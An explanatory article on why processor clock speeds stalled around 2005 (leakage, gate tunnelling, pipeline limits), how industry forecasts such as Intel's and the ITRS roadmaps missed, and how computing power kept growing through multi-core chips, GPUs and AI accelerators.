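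Most of the heat still came from switching, not leakage. Horowitz and colleagues report that the most efficient designs leak about 30% as much power as they use for switching, so designers accepted that much leakage on purpose. Leakage had a more important effect, which was to stop the threshold voltage from falling. The supply voltage then had to stay where it was, so the energy used by each switching event fell far more slowly than before.

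A designer could still choose a lower voltage and accept a slower chip. Horowitz and colleagues modelled a simple 90 nm circuit and found that a small increase in speed required about 60 times as much extra energy at 1.0 volt as at 0.55 volts. Several slow processors can therefore do the same total work as one fast processor with less energy, which is why manufacturers turned to multi-core chips.

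### The gate insulation ran out of atoms

Dennard's rules also require thinner insulation between the gate and the channel. Manufacturers had thinned this layer of silicon dioxide from about 100 nanometres in the 1960s to 1.2 nanometres, or five atoms, in 2003. At that thickness an electron behaves as a wave wider than the layer, so it can appear on the other side without having the energy to cross, which physicists call tunnelling. Bohr and colleagues say that the current through the insulation first became noticeable in the chips of 2001 and was about 100 times as strong two years later. Intel did not make the insulation any thinner in its next generation of chips, at 65 nm.

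Engineers solved this problem by changing the insulating material. The gate's control over the channel depends on the insulation's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. (The dielectric constant is also written as k, but it is unrelated to Dennard's k.) Silicon dioxide has a constant of about 4, so a material with a constant of 16 could be four times as thick, nearly 5 nanometres, and have the same electrical effect while blocking far more of the tunnelling.

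Intel began looking for such a "high-k" material in the mid-1990s and settled on one based on hafnium. Early samples trapped stray charge in tiny gaps until engineers learned to deposit the material one layer of atoms at a time. Vibrations in the new insulation also slowed electrons in the channel, so Intel had to replace the silicon gate with a metal one to suppress the vibrations. It started mass production in 2007. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* reports that Texas Instruments, IBM and IBM's partners also committed to hafnium.

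The new materials cut leakage through the gate by a factor of more than ten. Compared with the previous generation, the transistors could carry 25% more current for the same leakage through the channel, or leak less than a fifth as much for the same current. Intel could make this useful gain only once. Electrons could still get over the barrier in the channel, and the 60-millivolt limit still applied.

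Clock speeds did not start climbing again after 2007, which suggests that tunnelling through the gate was not the main obstacle to faster clocks. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) summarises an article in *Science* by Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon, who reported that supply voltages were still stuck at about 1 volt and that raising clock speeds as in the past would produce too much heat.

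### Shorter stages stopped paying off

Faster transistors had supplied only part of the growth in clock speed. To separate that part from the rest, engineers measure each stage of a processor's assembly line, or pipeline, in gate delays. One gate delay is the time the simplest logic circuit takes to drive four copies of itself.

clock speed = 1 ÷ (gate delays per stage × duration of one gate delay)

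Smaller transistors raise clock speed by shortening the gate delay. Designers can also raise it by spreading each instruction over more pipeline stages, which leaves fewer gate delays in each stage. *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4* (Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, 2002) attributes the growth in clock speed over the preceding decade equally to smaller transistors and longer pipelines. In Gelsinger's figures for Intel's chips in the 1990s, design accounts for less of the growth, about a third on a logarithmic scale.

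Longer pipelines bring diminishing returns, because every stage needs about two gate delays to store its result and pass it on. Suppose an instruction involves 120 gate delays of useful work:

| Stages | Gate delays per stage | Clock speed compared with 10 stages | Total time for one instruction (gate delays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 1.0 | 140 |
| 20 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 1.75 | 160 |
| 40 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2.8 | 200 |

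The clock runs nearly three times as fast with 40 stages as with 10, but each instruction takes longer to finish, so a purely serial program would gain nothing. Long pipelines also waste more work when the processor predicts the wrong next instruction, because it must discard everything it started on the wrong path.

Hrishikesh and colleagues simulated a range of processor designs without accounting for power consumption. Ordinary programs ran fastest with eight gate delays per pipeline stage, six for work and two for overhead. Even if designers ignored heat, further pipelining could at most double the performance of the designs of the day, which had roughly 12 to 16 gate delays per stage, according to estimates collected in Real World Tech's *Revisiting the FO4 Metric*.

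Designers who took heat into account could gain nothing more by shortening pipeline stages to raise the clock speed. Switching power rises in proportion to clock speed, and the circuits that hold results between stages add to that. *Optimizing pipelines for power and performance* found that the best stage length for power and speed together was about 18 gate delays, which was longer than the stages in existing processors.

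Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, in 2004, and Danowitz and colleagues describe a general shift to designs that do more work in each pipeline stage. They also found that transistors kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled. Going from 12 gate delays per stage to 18 lowers the clock speed by a third, so transistors must become 1.5 times as fast to restore it. Some of the stall after 2005 was therefore a one-time effect of returning to shorter pipelines.

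Clock speeds would have grown more slowly even if the voltage had kept falling. Without further gains from pipelining, they would have risen 1.4-fold per generation instead of doubling. With a new generation every two years, that is about 18% a year, less than half the earlier rate of almost 40%. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from 2002 would therefore have been wrong within a few years even without the leakage problem.

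### Moore's law carried on

Dennard scaling ended around 2005, but transistor counts kept growing in line with Moore's law. Danowitz and colleagues found that from 90 nm onwards, manufacturers introduced a new generation of smaller transistors about every two years, slightly more often than before.

Under Dennard's rules, voltage should fall by 29% in each generation. The trends that Kogge fitted to real chips work out to a fall of 21% per generation before 2004 and only about 7% afterwards.

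With a fixed clock speed, designers only had to deal with a 1.4-fold rise in heat per generation. Horowitz and colleagues suggested that they could keep lowering the voltage slowly, leave more of the transistors idle at any moment, or make the chip smaller. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* argues that without Dennard scaling the heat from ever more transistors would eventually melt the chip, but this assumes that nothing else changes.

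Dennard and colleagues worked through an example in which voltage fell slowly over the two generations from 65 nm to 32 nm. They projected that a chip could hold four times as many processors for the same total power, each about 32% faster, whereas the original rules would have made each one twice as fast. They assumed that manufacturers could make transistors far more uniform than they were in 2006, when leakage varied tenfold.

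### What limits clock speed in 2025 and 2026

Heat and voltage still limit processor speed. According to Sheng (2025), in *Steep-Switching Electronic Devices and a Bio-Inspired Perspective*, the 60-millivolt rule still limits how far conventional transistors can reduce switching power and leakage. Better manufacturing has brought real transistors closer to 60 millivolts but can't take them below it. Lundstrom (2015) fitted a model to measurements of Intel's 14 nm transistors and got 75 millivolts.

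Running an existing chip faster generally requires a higher voltage, which makes the transistors switch sooner. If clock speed and voltage rise in proportion, switching power grows with the cube of the clock speed, so a 10% faster clock takes 33% more power. Manufacturers therefore save the highest clock speeds for times when the rest of the chip has little to do. Horowitz and colleagues describe an early case from 2005, a version of Intel's Itanium server processor that raised its voltage and clock speed for serial programs and lowered them for parallel ones to keep its power constant.

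When only one core of a desktop chip is working, the chip uses less power than its limit allows. Clock speed is then limited by the heat concentrated in that core and the highest voltage its transistors can withstand without wearing out.

Wires are another obstacle to faster processors, and better cooling would only partly remove it. Long wires have become slower as they have become thinner, and Kogge notes that a signal can no longer cross a chip within one clock cycle. Dennard and colleagues show that copper conducts less well in very narrow wires because electrons scatter off the sides. At a much higher clock speed, a core would spend more cycles waiting for data from elsewhere on the chip.

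The 60-millivolt limit is proportional to absolute temperature, so a chip at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C, would need only about 15 millivolts. Dennard and colleagues discussed cold operation as a possible future direction. Another approach is to build a transistor whose electrons don't have to climb over the barrier. *A subthermionic tunnel field-effect transistor with an atomically thin channel* (2015) demonstrated one that switches by tunnelling, the effect that had ruined the old gate insulation. At its best it needed 3.9 millivolts for a tenfold change in current. Ten years later, Sheng was still calling for research into materials and devices that could get below the limit.

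## How wrong were the clock-speed forecasts, and was the limit foreseen?

The chip industry's own forecasts of clock speed were wrong in both directions. Intel's 1989 forecast for 2000 was far too low, and a 2001 forecast for 2010 by one of its executives was at least six times too high. Engineers had described the heat problem in print long before it stopped clock speeds from rising, some of them in the same documents that forecast 10 GHz and more.

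### What Intel expected

In 1989 Patrick Gelsinger and colleagues at Intel extrapolated 20 years of data to predict that a microprocessor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors, a clock speed above 250 MHz and throughput above 750 MIPS. The Pentium 4, which went on sale in late 2000, had 42 million transistors, ran at 1.5 GHz and could reach 4,500 MIPS. The transistor forecast was about a fifth too high, while clock speed and throughput were six times the forecast minimum. Gelsinger acknowledged in the 2001 conference address that Intel had "clearly underestimated" the gains.

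The 1989 forecast of 250 MHz by 2000 looks like an extrapolation of the long-run average growth rate. Intel's clock speeds had grown about 22% a year between the 4004 of 1971 and the 25 MHz 80486 of 1989, and the forecast required 23% a year. After 1989, growth sped up to about 45% a year.

When the Pentium 4 was new, Intel told the hardware review site AnandTech that its 2005 processors would have at least 400 million transistors and run at 10 GHz on less than 1 volt. The voltage mattered as much as the clock speed, because lowering it from the Pentium 4's 1.7 volts to 1 volt would have cut the energy per switch by about two-thirds. Desktop chips reached only 3.8 GHz in 2005, and supply voltages had stopped falling at a little over 1 volt.

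Gelsinger ended the 2001 address with a forecast for 2010. A fair chip to compare it with is the Core i7 of 2010, using Hennessy and Patterson's figures:

| | Forecast for 2010 | Core i7, 2010 | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1 billion | 1.17 billion | 0.85 |
| Clock speed | 20–30 GHz | 3.33 GHz | 6–9 |
| Operations per second | over 1 trillion | 50 billion | at least 20 |

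The transistor forecast was accurate for a desktop chip but too low for the largest chips. The Intel lecture *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) already lists a chip with 1.7 billion transistors for 2005. The clock-speed forecast was far too high, even compared with IBM's fastest server processors of the time, which ran at about 5 GHz.

Throughput fell short by more than clock speed did, but the shortfall in clock speed explains most of the gap. A trillion operations per second at 20 to 30 GHz is 33 to 50 operations per cycle, and the Core i7 could complete 15. At the clock speed Gelsinger expected, the Core i7 would have reached 300 to 450 billion operations per second, within a factor of about three of the forecast. The textbook's throughput figure is for four cores, but the Core i7 with 1.17 billion transistors had six, so the shortfall was somewhat smaller.

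How far the forecast missed also depends on what counts as an operation. One instruction can do the same arithmetic on several numbers at once, and counting the arithmetic on each number as a separate operation would roughly double the Core i7's figure. Graphics chips sold in 2010 exceeded a trillion operations per second at much lower clock speeds, but Gelsinger was forecasting general-purpose microprocessors.

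### Intel cancels Tejas

Intel planned to reach its higher clock speeds with successors to the Pentium 4 that had even longer pipelines. According to TechSpot, Intel unveiled one, code-named Tejas, in early 2003 and aimed to launch it at 7 GHz or more, when mainstream processors were just passing 3 GHz. An early sample was reportedly rated at 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz, compared with 84 watts for a Pentium 4 of the same generation at that speed. At 7 GHz, the same design would have needed well over 300 watts even without a higher voltage, while the practical limit was about 120 watts.

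In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas and its server version, ending the line of designs that was supposed to reach 10 GHz. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributes the decision to power consumption and to trouble producing high-frequency chips at 90 nm. Intel instead brought its dual-core processors forward by 12 to 18 months. A month earlier, Sun Microsystems had dropped its UltraSparc 5 in favour of a four-core design.

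Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief technology officer, had told developers that February, three years after the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz, that the company would rely more on multiple cores and less on clock speed. Intel also planned to stop marketing its processors by clock speed. The analyst Nathan Brookwood, quoted by R&D World, wondered whether multi-core chips had started to look better to Intel or the alternative had started to look worse. People outside the chip companies had also noticed the change by September 2006, when Keast (2006) reported in a talk at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that processor speed had stalled for the first time in 35 years, at about 4 GHz.

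### The industry's roadmap

A single company's forecast may be partly advertising, but the chip industry also maintained a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). More than 800 people contributed to it in 2001. Its full editions, published every two years, included a table of future clock speeds.

According to the 2007 edition of the ITRS, every edition up to 2000 used a model in which clock speed kept doubling with each generation of transistors. The published numbers rose more slowly. The 1999 figures, reprinted in the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, rise about 1.7-fold per generation, from 1.25 GHz in 1999 to 3.5 GHz in 2005, which was nearly right, and 10 GHz in 2011.

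The 1999 edition also had a slower forecast for signals that cross the whole chip, which reached 3 GHz in 2011. Processors did run at close to that speed, but not because of slow wires, which the forecasters had expected to be the limit. Designers got around slow wires by letting a signal take several cycles to cross the chip.

The 2001 edition ended the assumption of doubling. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) gives three reasons, all to do with pipelines:

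- A circuit cannot produce a clean clock pulse in less than six to eight gate delays.
- Storing results between stages takes up a growing share of each cycle as stages get shorter.
- Basic tasks, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or fetching data from the nearest cache, need about 14 to 16 gate delays.

The engineers therefore held the clock period at 16 gate delays from the 90 nm generation onwards, so clock speeds could grow only through faster transistors. Even so, their forecasts were higher than those of 1999, partly because transistors were shrinking ahead of the 1999 schedule. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the roadmap's design group, reproduces their forecasts of 5.2 GHz in 2005, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

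A chart in the same slides includes a slower scenario from the 2000 update, labelled "w/o innovation", in which clock speed doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Its figure for 2011, 3.4 GHz, was almost exactly right. But its figure for 2005, 1.7 GHz, was less than half the real one, so much of its accuracy for 2011 was luck.

The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005), published the year after Intel cancelled Tejas, made the roadmap's assumptions about pipelines more optimistic. It reduced the clock period from 16 gate delays to 12, which by itself would make the clock a third faster. After that, it projected that clock speed would rise as fast as transistors improved, about 17% a year.

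The large correction came two years later. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) started its forecast at 4.7 GHz for 2007, about half the 9.3 GHz that the 2003 edition had forecast for that year. It also cut the growth rate from 17% to about 8% a year, or at most 1.25-fold per generation. A footnote explained that clock speeds had recently slowed and that designers would have to give up some speed to keep a chip within 200 watts. Transistors would still get 17% faster each year, but processors would use only about half of that improvement. The 2011 edition lowered the rate again to about 4%, although it also changed how it measured clock speed.

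| Forecast | Year forecast | Clock speed forecast (GHz) | Actual (GHz) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| ITRS, 1999 | 2005 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Intel, about 2000 | 2005 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2005 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 | 3.3 | 6–9 |
| ITRS, 2007 | 2010 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
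| ITRS, 2007 | 2022 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 2.5 |

The actual figures are for leading desktop processors. IBM's server chips came much closer to the 2007 edition's forecasts for 2007 and 2010, but no chip on the market in 2022 came near 14 GHz.

### Who saw the limit coming

In 1974, Dennard and colleagues named leakage as the exception to their scaling rules. They were particularly concerned about memory chips, which lose their contents if too much charge leaks away.

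In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling with the supply voltage, and judged that leakage and tunnelling would not cause much trouble until 2004. That was a good estimate, since both had become serious by the 90 nm generation of 2003. Students could read the warning in Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits*. The industry had escaped an earlier power crisis by switching to CMOS circuits, but the 1995 and 2003 editions both say that this time "there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner".

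Some warnings from that period were wrong. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, citing a 1995 paper by Meindl, puts the shortest workable channel for an ordinary transistor at about 100 nm, or about 50 nm with a better distribution of impurities in the silicon. The calculation assumes that the gate insulation must be 3 nm thick to prevent tunnelling. Manufacturers had thinned it to 1.2 nm by 2003 and accepted the extra current. Engineers who had seen several such limits announced and then passed had some reason to discount the next one.

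The 1999 edition of the roadmap also warned that a "Red Brick Wall" could block further scaling by 2005, and the 2001 edition said this could happen as early as 2003. Kahng defines a "red brick" as a technology requirement with no known solution. The dates were about right for the end of clock-speed growth, but transistors kept shrinking.

Gelsinger's 2001 address is the clearest case of someone describing the problem and then forecasting as if it would go away. Citing a 1999 paper by Borkar and colleagues on low-power design, Gelsinger extended the existing trends in transistor counts, chip size, voltage and clock speed, and found that processors would soon need a "prohibitively large" amount of power. Gelsinger concluded that "business as usual" would not work.

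Gelsinger also cited a rule that Fred Pollack had presented in 1999. In any one generation of transistors, a new processor design took up about twice the area of the previous one but was only 1.4 times as fast. Performance grew as the square root of area, which Gelsinger called being "on the wrong side of a square law".

Gelsinger then listed four remedies: special-purpose circuits, several processors on one chip, processors that switch to other work while they wait for data, and larger caches. All four came into wide use, and they raise performance for a given amount of power without increasing clock speed.

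The forecast of 20 to 30 GHz came a few paragraphs later. Had clock speed kept doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz in early 2001, it would have reached about 34 GHz nine years later. Gelsinger's range was between a tenth and two-fifths below that trend. He introduced it as a bold prediction in the spirit of Intel's 1989 forecasts, which had turned out to be too cautious.

### Nickel's review of the roadmaps

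Sebastian Nickel examined this record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. He concluded that people in the industry knew about the physical limits long before those limits became critical, but were much less certain whether anyone would find a way around them. Even so, the roadmap editions up to 2005 were far too optimistic about both clock speed and supply voltage, and the 2007 edition was much more pessimistic about both.

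The 2001 edition gives three reasons why clock speed would stop doubling, and the 2003 and 2005 editions give four. Nickel was puzzled that the list didn't include a limit on the chip's total power until 2007, several years after heat had become the main obstacle.

Other passages in the roadmaps make this less strange. One of the four reasons in the 2005 ITRS chapter is that the limits of affordable cooling discourage very deep pipelines. The engineers used this argument about heat only against shorter pipeline stages, not against faster clocks in general.

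The 2001 ITRS chapter also warns, separately from its three reasons, that cooling limits "cannot continue to support" the historical growth in clock speed. It projects that processors designed with existing techniques would exceed those limits more than 20-fold by 2016, the end of the roadmap. The 2005 chapter repeats the warning but puts the excess at nearly 4-fold by 2020. Between the two editions, the estimate of how much heat a package could eventually remove rose from 50 to 200 watts per square centimetre, which would account for most of the apparent improvement.

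The engineers clearly knew about heat, yet they calculated a 20-fold excess in these chapters and left the clock speeds in the table unchanged. The most likely explanation is that they produced the table by multiplying a fixed number of gate delays by the expected delay of future transistors, without accounting for power.

The expected transistor delay was itself a goal. Kahng says the aim for high-performance chips was a 17% annual increase in transistor speed, and calls this the "historical rate". The 2001 ITRS chapter adds that engineers had interpreted past clock-speed trends as requirements for future transistors, which led to high leakage and extremely thin insulation. The reasoning was partly circular, because the new clock-speed forecast relied on a transistor target that came from the old clock-speed trend.

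Meeting the target would have required transistors that worked at extremely low voltages. The device table in Kahng's slides shows the threshold voltage falling from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2013, with leakage rising 1,000-fold by 2016. It puts the supply voltage at 0.6 volts in 2010, when real chips still used about 1 volt. The 2007 edition raised the 2010 figure back to 1.0 volt.

### Predictions or targets?

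Nickel emailed several industry insiders to ask whether the 2007 revisions showed that earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown, or only that the industry had kept ambitious targets until it had to give them up. Most replies dealt with the technical causes. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to choose. He wrote that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", that predicting the future is difficult, and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

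One reason to call the roadmap's clock-speed figures failed predictions is that the foreword to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) describes the document as one that "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry" over the next 15 years. The 2007 correction also looks like a revision of a missed forecast, since it came after clock speeds had slowed and cites that slowdown as a reason.

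There is better evidence that the numbers were targets. The roadmap was meant to let makers of equipment and materials know what chip manufacturers would need, so that everything would be ready at the same time. Kahng's slides say that it "sets requirements" for suppliers, and list "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in producing it. For the 2000 update, the ITRS committee considered three schedules for shrinking transistors and based its tables on the "most aggressive" one. A committee trying to predict the most likely outcome would not normally pick the most optimistic schedule.

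Ambition cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the roadmap was too cautious about transistors. The 2001 edition assumed that a new generation would arrive every three years after 2004, but manufacturers kept introducing one about every two years. Earlier predictions of a slowdown had also been wrong. In the slides, Kahng adds "so we have said before" to a note that the pace for memory chips should return to three years.

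The same process therefore produced transistor-size targets that the industry beat and clock-speed targets that it missed by a factor of three or more. Apart from any general ambition, the clock-speed targets contained a specific mistake. They let clock speed rise with transistor speed without checking whether the chips could be cooled. The roadmap's engineers had the information to correct this in 2001. Gelsinger's forecast is harder to excuse because it was one executive's prediction and, unlike the roadmap, did not coordinate anyone's investments.

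Dennard's remark about betting explains why experts might reasonably carry on like this. His example was Texas Instruments, which he thought had quit too early. A chip company that plans for 10 GHz and gets 4 GHz has to cancel a design, as Intel did with Tejas, but one that wrongly decides progress is over can fall permanently behind its competitors. Nickel likewise concluded that the best bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. An outsider trying to predict chip speeds in 2010 didn't face those payoffs, and had little reason to treat the industry's planning figures as forecasts.

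## How did computing power keep growing without faster clocks?

Computing power kept growing because chip designers used their extra transistors to carry out more operations at the same time. They put several processors, or cores, on each chip, and later built chips that consist largely of small arithmetic circuits. At its peak rate, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2026 does about two million times as many operations per second as the fastest Pentium 4 of 2005, although its clock is slower. Only programs that could divide their work gained from this, so neural networks benefited while much ordinary software did not.

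### Two small cores instead of one large one

Before 2005, designers put much of each new supply of transistors into a single core. The added circuits found instructions in a program that didn't depend on each other, so the core could start several at once. KubeDojo's history *The Multicore Wall* reports that by 2006, researchers at Berkeley considered the shortage of such instructions one of the main barriers to faster processors. Adding transistors to a core brought diminishing returns, in line with Pollack's rule that a core's performance grows only with the square root of its area.

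Suppose a new generation of transistors lets a manufacturer fit twice as much logic into the same space. One core of double size runs every program 1.4 times as fast. Two copies of the old core run a serial program no faster than before, but they can do up to twice as much work if it can be divided between them. In *Thousand Core Chips* (2007), the Intel engineer Borkar, who wanted to put many more cores on a chip, gave the gain in practice as 70–80%.

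Borkar imagined a chip with a billion transistors for logic and compared three ways of dividing them. The table applies Pollack's rule to each, taking the speed of a 100-million-transistor core as 1:

| Design | Speed of each core | Throughput of the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cores of 100 million transistors | 1 | 10 |
| 100 cores of 10 million | 0.32 | 32 |
| 1,000 cores of 1 million | 0.1 | 100 |

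Running more cores at a slower clock speed also gets more work from the same power. Borkar estimated that a core running at half its top clock speed needs only about 0.7 times the voltage. Switching power is proportional to clock speed and to the square of the voltage, so the core uses 0.5 × 0.7², or about a quarter, of its full power. Four such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and do twice the work.

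Kunle Olukotun's group at Stanford argued for putting several processors on one chip in 1996, and IBM sold a dual-core server processor in 2001. Servers were well suited to the design because they handle many separate requests at once. Gelsinger noted in 2001 that throughput on such work rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. Dual-core desktop processors followed in 2005 with Intel's Pentium D and AMD's Athlon 64 X2.

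### Amdahl's law

Extra cores speed up only the part of a job that can be split. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967, and engineers now write it as a formula, in which *s* is the fraction of the work that is serial and *N* is the number of processors:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

A job that takes 100 minutes on one processor might include 95 minutes of work that can be split among processors and 5 minutes that cannot. With 1,000 processors, the 95 minutes shrink to under six seconds but the 5 minutes remain, so the job runs 19.6 times as fast. Ten processors would make it 6.9 times as fast and a hundred 16.8 times, so the last 900 add very little. No number of processors can make the job more than 20 times as fast.

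Amdahl's law also limits how small the cores should be. Borkar compared a chip with 12 large cores to one with 144 small ones, each a twelfth of the size and about a third as fast. On perfectly divisible work, the small cores have about three and a half times the throughput. But if 5% of the job is serial, then by Amdahl's law the 12 large cores are 7.7 times as fast as a single large core, and the 144 small ones only about 5 times as fast. Borkar proposed mixing a few large cores with many small ones, and keeping the small ones busy with several programs at once.

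The formula assumes the job stays the same size. People who get a bigger computer often give it a bigger job, and if all the added work is divisible, the serial fraction shrinks. Ten times as much divisible work would reduce the serial fraction in the example from 5% to about 0.5% and raise the maximum speedup from 20 to 191. AI researchers later did much the same by training larger networks.

### What ordinary software lost

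For decades, a program ran faster on each new computer without anyone rewriting it. In December 2004 Herb Sutter, a software architect at Microsoft, told programmers that this "free lunch" was over. In a passage quoted by KubeDojo, he wrote that programs that run as a single sequence of steps were "likely not to get much faster any more for now", except from larger caches. To speed them up, programmers would have to find work that could be done in parallel.

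Sutter was right to hedge, because serial programs kept getting faster after 2004. The gains were far slower than before, and they came from better core designs as well as larger caches.

Neil Thompson of MIT studied how the switch to multi-core chips affected businesses. The switch had come as a surprise, so he could treat it as a natural experiment and compare firms before and after 2005. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2023) summarises his finding that firms whose software was ill-suited to several cores benefited much less from later chips than other firms did. Because his study compares groups of firms, it can't show how much all of them lost when clock speeds stopped rising.

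### Why neural networks divide so well

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which training adjusts, and adds up the results. Computing a layer for many examples at once amounts to multiplying two tables of numbers, called matrices.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices produces a million numbers, each the sum of 1,000 products. No sum depends on another, so a million processors could each compute one. Each sum can also be split among processors that add the products in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one number remains after ten rounds. The whole calculation takes a billion multiplications and nearly a billion additions, but its longest chain of dependent steps is one multiplication and ten additions.

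Matrix multiplication also works well with slow memory. The two matrices contain two million numbers, and each number is used in 1,000 multiplications. A chip that keeps the numbers close to its arithmetic circuits can therefore do many multiplications for each one it fetches from slow memory.

### Researchers adopt graphics chips

The hardware for this kind of work already existed in gaming computers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the colours of millions of pixels, most of them independently, so it has many small cores and relatively little of an ordinary processor's control circuitry.

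In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained networks on a GPU with 240 cores and on an ordinary dual-core processor running at 3.16 GHz. The GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast, with the largest gains on the largest networks. For a network with 45 million weights, it processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the ordinary processor took more than a day. Training a four-layer network with about 100 million weights took around a day on the GPU instead of several weeks. The GPU was only about ten times as fast on a design that used many small matrices.

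To get these speedups, the researchers had to limit how much time was spent copying data to and from the GPU. Copying took up most of the roughly 20 milliseconds needed to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, so they kept the weights in the GPU's own memory and sent it training examples in large blocks.

In 2012 Google still used ordinary processors to train a network with a billion connections. The training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores, according to *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012). The same year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network with 60 million weights on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. An entry combining several such networks won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the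 runner-up. The two projects differed in aims and network size, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure the GPU's advantage. But the Toronto result persuaded many researchers to switch to GPUs.

### From a Pentium 4 to a 2026 accelerator

Chipmakers went on to design hardware specifically for neural networks. An **accelerator** is a chip, such as a GPU, built to do many similar calculations at once. According to Gustavus Adolphus College, specialised circuits became attractive once the energy per switching event stopped halving with each generation. A chip could then no longer use twice as many transistors at the same power, so designers had to get more useful work out of each switching event. Horowitz and colleagues had pointed out in 2005 that specialised hardware can save both time and energy by avoiding the overhead of a general-purpose design.

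NVIDIA's Rubin GPU of 2026 has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, according to the company's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*. Besides its general-purpose arithmetic units, it has 896 Tensor Cores, circuits for multiplying small blocks of matrices. NVIDIA's specifications give separate throughput figures for numbers of different bit lengths, which makes it possible to break down the gain in computing power since 2005.

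The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz and could complete at most four 32-bit arithmetic operations per cycle, or 15.2 billion per second. NVIDIA's specifications don't list a clock speed for Rubin, but its 32-bit throughput implies about 2.3 GHz if each of its 224 processing blocks has 128 general-purpose arithmetic units, as in the previous generation.

| Source of the gain | Pentium 4, 2005 | Rubin, 2026 | Factor |
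|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.8 GHz | about 2.3 GHz | 0.6 |
| 32-bit operations per cycle in general-purpose units | 4 | about 57,000 | 14,000 |
| Using matrix units | none | 2,000 trillion operations per second instead of 130 trillion | 15 |
| Using 4-bit numbers | none | 35,000 trillion operations per second instead of 2,000 trillion | 17.5 |
| **Total throughput** | **15.2 billion per second** | **35,000 trillion per second** | **2.3 million** |

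Lower clock speeds reduced computing power, but operations per cycle, counting both kinds of unit, rose about 220,000-fold even without switching to 4-bit numbers. A little of that increase also comes from lower precision, because the matrix units round 32-bit numbers before multiplying them.

Shorter numbers help because they need much smaller circuits. In long multiplication, two 32-digit numbers require 1,024 digit-by-digit products, while two 4-digit numbers require 16, and the same applies to binary digits, or bits. Neural networks can tolerate the rounding because each result combines many terms, whose small errors partly cancel out. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, which have gained far less speed. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* notes that Rubin performs 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second, fewer than NVIDIA's Hopper generation did four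 years earlier.

Higher transistor counts explain only part of the increase. Rubin has roughly 2,000 times as many transistors as the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 of 2005, which had about 170 million. Moore's law would predict a factor of about 1,450 over 21 years. The rest, more than a thousandfold, comes from devoting more of the chip to arithmetic and making the arithmetic simpler. A Rubin also costs far more and uses far more power than a Pentium 4, so throughput per dollar has grown much less than throughput per chip.

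These are all peak figures. NVIDIA advertises Rubin at 50,000 trillion operations per second, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* describes this as a "sparse" figure, which applies when the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The table uses the figure without that shortcut.

Amdahl's law also applies inside the chip. The matrix units in NVIDIA's Rubin do twice as much per cycle as those in its predecessor, Blackwell. Language models also need exponentials, which other circuits compute, and NVIDIA says that computing exponentials can become the bottleneck as matrix multiplication gets faster. NVIDIA therefore raised Rubin's throughput for 16-bit exponentials to four times Blackwell's.

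### Where parallel training reaches its limits

Developers train their largest networks on many thousands of accelerators, but parts of the process remain serial. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, works out how to change every weight to reduce the error, and makes the changes. The next step needs the new weights, so it can't begin until the current one ends. Within a step, the layers must also run in order, first forward through the network and then backward.

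One way to use more chips is to give each step a larger batch and divide the examples among them. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, so training needs fewer steps. But the benefit runs out. In a simple model that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

steps needed = minimum number of steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. With a batch ten times larger, it takes 1.1 times the minimum. Using ten times as many chips therefore cuts the number of steps by only 45% and multiplies the total computation by 5.5.

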